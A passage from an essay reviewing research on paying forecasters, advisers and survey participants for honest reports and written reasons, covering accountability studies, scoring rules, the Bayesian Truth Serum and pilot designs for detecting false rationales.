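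A court choosing among the people willing to work for it would therefore get experts who support the death penalty slightly more than their profession does, though the survey measured only what people said they would do. A single appointed expert may also want the court to appoint him again, and he has no opponent to point out what he leaves out. Pointing out omissions was the main advantage of having an opponent in Michael and colleagues' debates.

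Appointing several experts at random from a list would deal with some of this. An intermediary could also send experts the file without saying which side asked for it. This would remove the information that swayed Murrie and colleagues' experts, though not any opinions experts already hold. Forecasting organisers can do much the same by not telling forecasters which answer they hope for.

### When having to explain helps

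A writer may want to please or impress a reader even when no money depends on it. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on what happens when people expect to justify themselves to someone. It concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn they will have to justify themselves before they form an opinion, and if they don't know the audience's views. It also helps if they expect the audience to be well informed and to care about accuracy and how they reached their judgement. People who know the audience's views tend to move towards them, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said.

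Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) found all three responses in one experiment, reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They asked 325 people for their thoughts and opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some expected to remain completely anonymous, and others expected to justify their opinions to another participant. Half wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions and half afterwards. The table shows complexity and opinions, both on scales from 1 to 7. Complexity measures how far someone recognised and connected different sides of an issue, and higher opinion scores are more liberal.

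| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

The forecaster usually writes her rationale after entering 0.7, like the participants who gave their opinions before writing their thoughts. Among those participants, the ones who expected an audience wrote simpler thoughts, while the anonymous ones wrote thoughts about as complex as those of people who hadn't yet given an opinion. A payer who wants a record of how she reached a forecast should therefore keep her from expecting to defend it. A payer who wants her to think harder should tell her, before she forms a view, that she will have to explain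 it to an informed reader whose opinions she doesn't know. Tetlock and colleagues measured how complex the thoughts were, not whether they were truthful, so neither recommendation guarantees truthful rationales.

Writers who expect to meet a reader can slant their reasoning towards his views even when he won't see the text. In one study, participants knew that their written thoughts were confidential, yet those who wrote their thoughts first listed an average of 2.00 liberal thoughts per issue when they expected to meet a liberal and 1.49 when they expected to meet a conservative. Some of these changes may not last. In Government Executive (2017), Tetlock describes "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's views and return to their own when the audience leaves.

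A reader's views are hard to keep secret from people who work for him regularly. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, found that managers who had to justify themselves sometimes emphasised what their colleagues would accept over what was most accurate. In an advertising agency, for example, the research department is likely to favour numbers and the creative department personal judgement. Organisers could rotate their readers, but forecasters who took the same training as the readers will still know what those readers learned to admire.

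### Judging the process or the result

Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion seems to favour judging people on how they reached an answer. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested this over ten months of the Good Judgment Project. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to be scored on accuracy, on process, or equally on both. Half of the process score came from other forecasters' ratings of the person's rationales, and half from counts of behaviours that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as including links in a rationale.

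Averaging each group's forecasts gave a quadratic loss of 0.28 for the accuracy group, 0.30 for the mixed group and 0.33 for the process group, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. But the process group's rationales did more to improve other people's forecasts.

The earlier laboratory studies mostly used short, stable tasks and let people justify themselves however they liked. Chang and colleagues' forecasters faced changing events and had guidelines to follow, and guidelines can discourage people from trying something better. Chang and colleagues tested only one way of scoring people's process, so their experiment doesn't show that every version would do worse.

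The payer therefore doesn't have to grade rationales to get accurate forecasts. Scoring only the forecast and paying a flat fee for the text should produce forecasts that are at least as accurate, though the text will probably be less useful to other forecasters.

### Whether a flat fee buys effort

A writer who earns the same for any text has little reason to work on it. One solution is to require a rationale that takes about as much effort to fake as to write honestly. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, tried this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers earn a set amount per task and can make more per hour by clicking at random. The workers judged how relevant web pages were to a search. In one version of the task, they also had to support each judgement with two or three sentences copied from the page.

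Across more than 10,000 judgements, workers were more accurate when they had to provide an excerpt, even though the researchers ignored the excerpts when calculating accuracy. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took an average of 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without. Raising the fee by about 7 per cent would keep these workers' hourly earnings the same. Newer workers may need a larger increase. An earlier study of trusted annotators found that collecting rationales roughly doubled the time they took.

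McDonnell and colleagues suggest that someone who picks an answer at random must still read the page to find a sentence that supports it, and so might as well do the task properly. Workers may also have feared that someone would check the excerpts. Software can easily confirm that a sentence appears on the page and is long enough, but free text is harder to check. McDonnell and colleagues mention earlier work in which people wrote a lot of unhelpful text in a required comment box.

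The experiment shows that a flat fee can buy effort if the payer asks for something specific. The excerpts may still not have been the workers' real reasons, because a worker could decide from the title and then look for a supporting sentence. The forecaster does the same when she finds the 2017 launch. Having to give an excerpt also changed workers' judgements, so the requirement would not suit a payer who wants to know how they judge pages without it.

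### Keeping the writer away from the standard

A flat fee gives up on rewarding good advice, which some payers can't afford to do. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proposes keeping the reward but preventing the adviser from influencing the standard that determines it. The proposal, called *settlement factorization*, is meant for organisations that act on written advice and later pay for it according to its quality, often using a language model for both jobs. In one example, several suppliers offer to move a company's computer system:

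1. The company turns each supplier's proposal into an official record of its claims, plans and forecasts.
2. It uses all the records to choose a supplier.
3. It pays each supplier according to a standard that the supplier's own proposal can't alter, such as hidden tests, a later audit or a judgement based on other people's reports.
4. It writes its public explanation from the record of its decision and the supporting evidence.

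A grader breaks the third rule if he learns about the 2017 launch from the forecaster's rationale and then decides that a good rationale should mention it. Paying the forecaster according to whether a missile flew satisfies the rule. The market-based schemes share this advantage.

The group's own decision is a poor basis for paying advisers, even though no single adviser controls it. Della Penna considers a decision that depends on two yes-or-no facts, with a separate group of advisers reporting on each. Suppose each group has 21 members, each right 70 per cent of the time, and pay can vary by $10. One false report rarely changes the decision, so under any payment based on the decision and the true answer, lying costs an adviser at most about 31 cents on average. If the company instead pays her $10 for agreeing with the majority of the other 20 people in her group, lying costs her about $3.74.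 But this assumes the others are honest, and they could all agree on a false answer.

In practice, an adviser may still have some influence over the standard. Della Penna proves that honest advice remains her best choice if

γ > D + 2Lε.

- γ is the least that a false report would cost her in expected pay if the standard were completely independent of her.
- D is the most she could gain outside the payment by steering the decision, for example by winning a contract.
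- L is the amount by which her pay can vary with the standard's verdict.
- ε is the leakage, meaning the most that the probability of any verdict can differ between the standard in use and the independent one.

A lie must cost her more than the sum of what she could gain by steering the decision and twice the leakage multiplied by the range of her pay. The leakage counts twice because the flawed standard might undervalue her honest report by as much as Lε and overvalue a false one by the same amount. The leakage includes any fixed bias she can exploit, such as a judge's preference for optimistic forecasts.

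If γ = $5, D = $2 and L = $10, the condition holds when ε is 0.1, because $5 is more than $2 + 2 × $10 × 0.1 = $4. It fails when ε is 0.2, because the right-hand side rises to $6. The theorem then no longer rules out that she gains by lying, though she may not.

The payer could try increasing the payments. Tripling every payment triples γ and L but doesn't change D, because the contract is still worth the same to her.

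| Leakage (ε) | Payments | Cost of lying (γ) | Amount it must exceed | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Original | $5 | $4 | Yes |
| 0.2 | Original | $5 | $6 | No |
| 0.2 | Tripled | $15 | $14 | Yes |
| 0.3 | Original | $5 | $8 | No |
| 0.3 | Tripled | $15 | $20 | No |

At a leakage of 0.2, high enough payments outweigh her interest in the contract. At 0.3, raising the payments makes the shortfall worse, because every extra dollar of pay also increases what she can earn by influencing the evaluator. Higher payments also don't help if the contract's value grows with them.

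Random audits work better against leakage. If the payer uses the independent standard for a random share of payments, the leakage falls by the same share. With ε = 0.2 and the original payments, he would have to audit more than a quarter of them. The adviser must not be able to tell from her own report whether an audit is likely, or she will lie only when it isn't.

Della Penna proposes experiments but reports none, and acknowledges that the method doesn't stop advisers from colluding or using several identities. The independent standard may also be wrong. Giving two jobs to separate copies of the same language model doesn't make the copies independent, because they may share the same biases.

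The condition also doesn't help with the forecaster's invented reason. If her pay depends only on her forecast and whether a missile flies, leakage is close to zero, but she earns the same whether she writes "I had a hunch" or cites the 2017 launch. For that lie γ is zero, and it stays zero however much her pay is multiplied. The payer would need a standard that depends on what really influenced her, as in the test with randomly chosen teammates' forecasts.

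## Whether participants respond to the payment rule as intended

People respond to what they think a payment rule rewards. If a forecaster misunderstands the rule or doesn't believe the payer, a proof that telling the truth pays best is little help in predicting what she will write.

### When clear information made answers worse

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the *binarized scoring rule*, a leading method of paying people to report probabilities. It resembles the quadratic rule, but the report determines the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of an amount of money. Someone who reports a probability q wins $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. Her overall chance of winning is highest if she reports her true belief, so in theory even people who dislike risk do best by reporting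 truthfully.

In each of the experiment's ten rounds, a computer chose a red or a blue urn, and students stated the chance that it had chosen the red one. The screen showed this chance, such as 8 in 10, so they only had to copy it. The chance varied between rounds. All students read that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. Groups of about 60 students differed in what else they learned.

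| What students learned about the payment | False reports |
|---|---|
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% |
| Also how the computer decides who wins, without figures | 24.5% |
| Also the chance of winning for every possible report | 41.5% |
| All of this, plus a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% |

Only 15 per cent of the students who saw the figures without a calculator reported the right number in every round, compared with 50 per cent of those who knew only that accuracy pays best. Another group started without the figures but learned after each round the chance of winning that their reports had earned. The share of false reports in this group rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two.

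The figures make a small lie look attractive. Suppose the chance of red is 0.8. A student who reports 0.8 wins 96 per cent of the time if the urn is red and 36 per cent if it is blue. Reporting 0.7 changes these to 91 and 51 per cent, a loss of 5 points if the urn is red and a gain of 15 if it is blue. Red is four times as likely, so her overall chance of winning falls from 84 to 83 per cent. The lie costs her 8 cents on average, and in return she has a decent chance of winning whichever urn comes up.

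Many students moved their reports towards 50 per cent. One explained that a 50–50 report would pay "75 percent of the time regardless of which urn was selected". With the calculator, reports no longer drifted towards the middle, but about a third were still false. The rule's payoffs were themselves part of the problem. When Danz and colleagues showed 162 other people the pairs of winning chances without asking for a probability, most failed to pick the best pair.

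*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) found that the original paper's results held up in robustness checks across settings and tasks. A review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concluded that the most popular ways of paying people to report their beliefs discourage truthful reports.

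These errors can change what a researcher concludes. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of confidence and competition, and used the binarized rule when asking participants how likely they were to have come first in a group of four. When participants saw no figures, men's answers were about 15 percentage points higher than those of women who had performed equally well. The gap was 4 points, and no longer statistically significant, when participants were shown the figures.

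A distorted forecast also spoils its rationale. A forecaster who believes 0.7 but enters 0.6 to hedge has to explain a number she doesn't believe. She could truthfully write "I entered 0.6 to be safe," but few people would expect a payer to want that answer.

### The truth serum with invented names

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, is harder to understand than the binarized rule. Researchers who use it usually tell participants only that truthful answers score higher.

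In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested the Bayesian truth serum by asking people which names, products and terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so the researchers could detect many of the false answers. Some participants also received a bonus for every item they claimed to know, which rewarded them for lying. In the first experiment, with 133 people, the bonus was 10 cents an item, and the truth serum paid $25 to people whose scores were in the top third. In the second, with 117 students, the bonus was 25 cents an item, and after each item those paid by the truth serum saw what both possible answers earned.

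| Payment | Invented items "recognised", first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for truth or exaggeration | 20% | 24% |
| Bonus for recognising items | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum and bonus | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum almost cancelled the effect of the bonus. Participants paid under the truth serum still recognised more than half of the real items, so they weren't just denying everything.

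The results could have come from telling participants that truth pays, rather than from the payment formula itself. Weaver and Prelec therefore paid 27 more people using truth-serum scores from the second experiment, without explaining the scores or asking for honesty. These people claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that they learned from the payments. In another experiment, people who signed an oath to tell the truth but earned a bonus for recognising items claimed 52 per cent of the invented ones, compared with 21 per cent for people who had the same bonus and the truth serum.

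But the truth serum can reward a lie when enough other people are lying. When Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the people in the first experiment who had only the bonus, claiming to know an invented item averaged 0.23 and admitting ignorance averaged 0.08. Nobody had promised this group a reward for truth, so their exaggeration is unsurprising.

Some false answers were probably sincere. Even with the truth serum, 54 per cent of people in the second experiment claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", presumably because it looks like "interjection". Payment can't correct sincere mistakes or rationalisation.

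### Two trials that found no benefit

Later trials asked for opinions. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen put seven questions from philosophy and psychology to 706 people in the United Kingdom, on topics such as torture and free choice. The study was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before data collection. Everyone earned £1.15, and people in the truth serum group earned another £1 if they scored in the top third. An earlier study by Schoenegger had found that the truth serum changed the answers to four of these questions. This time, none of the seven differed significantly from the answers of people paid only the flat amount, although one narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.007006, against a limit of 0.007). The trial could have missed small effects.

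Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, suspected that participants didn't trust the method or expect to receive the bonus. In a registered report, they randomly assigned 877 people to ordinary pay, the truth serum, or the truth serum with a bonus paid halfway through. In each of the survey's two parts, participants whose truth-serum scores were in the top half earned an extra 50 pence. Participants rated how far they agreed with statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". Neville and Williams expected the truth serum to increase agreement, because people tend to hide such views.

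Agreement fell under the truth serum instead of rising, and the interim payment made no detectable difference. Espinosa (2025), who oversaw the peer review, suggests in *Do interim payments promote honesty in self-report?* that follow-up studies could confirm the reversal, since the registered test looked only for an increase. Even so, the reversal is unlikely to be chance, because the data were about 25,000 times as likely if the truth serum changed the answers as if it did not.

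It is harder to say whether the answers became less honest, because nobody knew what these participants really thought. The payment could have reduced agreement by making people read more carefully, if some people under ordinary pay had agreed with statements carelessly. Or being told that an algorithm would judge their truthfulness may have made participants more guarded.

### Why the trials disagree

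The wording of the instructions probably isn't the main reason, because all three teams told participants that the method came from MIT and had appeared in the journal *Science*, and none explained the formula.

The experiments differed more in their stakes. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, a participant with an average chance of the $25 prize could expect about $8.33. The corresponding figure was about 33 pence for Schoenegger and Verheyen's participants and 50 pence for Neville and Williams's. People may not think hard for such small sums, but that doesn't explain why Neville and Williams's participants moved in the wrong direction.

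Distrust may also have played a part. Neville's thesis, also called *Does Truth Pay?* (2025), reviews trials in which participants doubted the method or the promised bonus. If people mainly doubted that the money would arrive, the interim payment should have helped. But half the people in that group received no bonus at the midpoint, which gave the honest people among them a reason to trust the method less.

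The difference in tasks seems to matter most when measuring whether the truth serum works. Weaver and Prelec gave people a clear reason to lie and could count many of the lies. Schoenegger and Verheyen's participants had little reason to hide their views on free choice, so the truth serum may have had little dishonesty to remove. *Paying for the Truth*, a field experiment with farmers, fits this explanation. The farmers reported on their neighbours, knowing the reports would help decide who won cash prizes. Without payments for accuracy, they lied in favour of family and friends. The payments improved the reports, and a variant of the truth serum worked about as well as the other payment rule.

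Some studies of sensitive topics did find more admissions with the truth serum. Neville describes a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists by John and colleagues, in which the truth serum determined donations to charity. The odds of admitting to falsifying data were 2.75 times as high with it as without it. In a study by Loughran and colleagues, young adults put their willingness to drive drunk in an imagined situation at 53 per cent on average with the truth serum and 37 per cent without it, but their answers about marijuana and texting while driving did not differ significantly. Like Neville and Williams, both teams treated more admissions as a sign of more honesty. Neither study was a registered report, so journals may have been more likely to publish them because they found an effect.

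The favourable trials give a payer who wants rationales some hope of discouraging deliberate lies. But recognising a name is a yes-or-no matter, and none of these trials paid people to write down their reasons.

### What to tell participants

Danz and colleagues are uneasy about telling participants only that truth pays best, though their results seem to favour it. Participants would be responding to a rule they can't see, whereas an incentive is meant to work because people see it and act on it. Weaver and Prelec are more comfortable with this approach, and warn that details of the truth serum may confuse people or encourage them to game it.

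Telling participants that accuracy gives them the best chance of winning, without showing the formula, isn't dishonest if the statement is true and they can ask for the details. Under the binarized rule it is true, whatever anyone else does. Danz and colleagues offered the details to the 60 students who had not seen them, and only one asked.

The same statement is less safe for the truth serum, because whether it is true depends on what other people do. Weaver and Prelec told participants that people who tell the truth "score higher overall", but the scores of the group with only the bonus show how this can be false. An honest payer would say that truthful answers should earn the most if most other people also answer truthfully. That is less persuasive, and it might make participants wonder whether others will be truthful.

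For written reasons, it is often false to tell participants that the truth earns the most. In Srinivasan and colleagues' deliberation mechanism, any reason that fits the forecast earns the same, so organisers would be lying if they told a forecaster that her real reasons would earn the most. They could honestly write: "Your forecast earns the most if it is what you believe. Your reasons do not affect your pay, and we need the real ones."

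Hiding the payoffs also won't work for long with regular forecasters, who see their scores and discuss them with each other. A payer can instead describe the procedure without listing the payoffs, as Danz and colleagues did for one group. The computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 100. If the event happens, the participant wins if her report is above the smaller number. If it doesn't, she wins if her report is below the larger one. This gives the same chances of winning as the formula, and the students who read it made only slightly more errors than those who knew only that accuracy pays best.

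Another option is to ask for a less precise forecast. Danz and colleagues suggest asking which outcome is most likely and paying a prize if it occurs. The forecaster can see at once that she should name the outcome she thinks is most likely.

### When enforcement weakens honesty

A rule that people understand may still make them less honest if it changes how they think about lying. In *Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty*, Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval (2021) gave public transport passengers a chance to keep money that wasn't theirs, in a situation unrelated to the journey. Passengers who had just been through a ticket inspection behaved less honestly than those who hadn't. According to the working-paper version, this was true whether or not they had paid their fare.

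Whether incentives weaken people's dislike of lying matters most for audits. Suppose a forecaster can earn a $3 bonus from a grader by inventing an analysis, but she would give up $3.50 to avoid lying, so she tells the truth. The payer then adds audits that would cost a liar $1 on average. If she dislikes lying as much as before, honesty is now worth $4.50 to her, and she still tells the truth. But if the audits make honesty feel like the payer's job, and she would now give up only $1.50 to avoid lying, honesty is worth $2.50 to her. That is less than the $3 bonus, so she lies.

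The study concerns inspections rather than payments for truth, and the effect appeared in a new setting where nobody was checking. Weaver and Prelec's participants became more honest while the truth serum determined their pay, but nobody tested them after those payments stopped. A payer who audits one project and relies on voluntary honesty in the next should be especially careful.

### Piloting a design with planted reasons

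A payer can test a design before using it by creating cases where he knows that a particular reason is false. Danz and colleagues' urns and Weaver and Prelec's invented names both work this way. For rationales, he can recreate the story about the 2017 launch:

1. Forecasters read about an imaginary country, so nobody has outside knowledge of it. Each sees one randomly chosen clue, such as a teammate's forecast, or no clue at all.
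2. They enter a probability, and the form locks it.
3. The form then shows everyone a respectable fact, such as the date of the country's last missile launch.
4. They write down what led them to their forecast, under the payment rule that the payer wants to test.

The form had already locked the forecast, so the launch date can't have influenced it, and anyone who gives the date as a reason is lying or misremembering. A comparison group paid a flat fee shows how often this happens without the new rule. If 30 per cent of that group cite the launch date, the payer needs about 290 people in each group to detect a fall to 20 per cent.

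He should also pay some forecasters to lie, as Weaver and Prelec did. He could offer half of each group an extra $2 for citing the launch date as a reason. If the new rule works, the bonus should increase false rationales much less under that rule than under the flat fee. Without the bonus, a low rate of lying might only mean that nobody had much to gain from lying.

Honest participants may not look for weaknesses in a rule, so the payer needs a separate group of forecasters who try to exploit them. These forecasters write two accounts of their reasoning for each forecast, one true and one false, and make the false one as profitable as they can. They earn whatever the rule awards to one of the two, chosen at random. Graders, partners or software score both accounts with no indication of which is true.

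The payer can then count how often the false account earns at least as much as the true one. If this happens in 120 of 200 pairs, the rate is 60 per cent, give or take about 7 points. The payer should also compare average earnings, because a noisy rule can favour the truth on average and still pay more for many individual lies. If false accounts earn $6 on average and true ones $5, lying earns $1 more on average, no matter how honest the other groups were.

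The pilot should show half the participants exactly how the rule pays and tell the rest only what the payer can truthfully say about it. If those who see the details give more false rationales, the rule fails the test Danz and colleagues proposed. The pilot should also run for at least ten rounds, because the first may be a poor guide to how regular forecasters will behave. In Danz and colleagues' study, students who gradually learned the payoffs made more false reports in later rounds, while some of Weaver and Prelec's participants became more honest.
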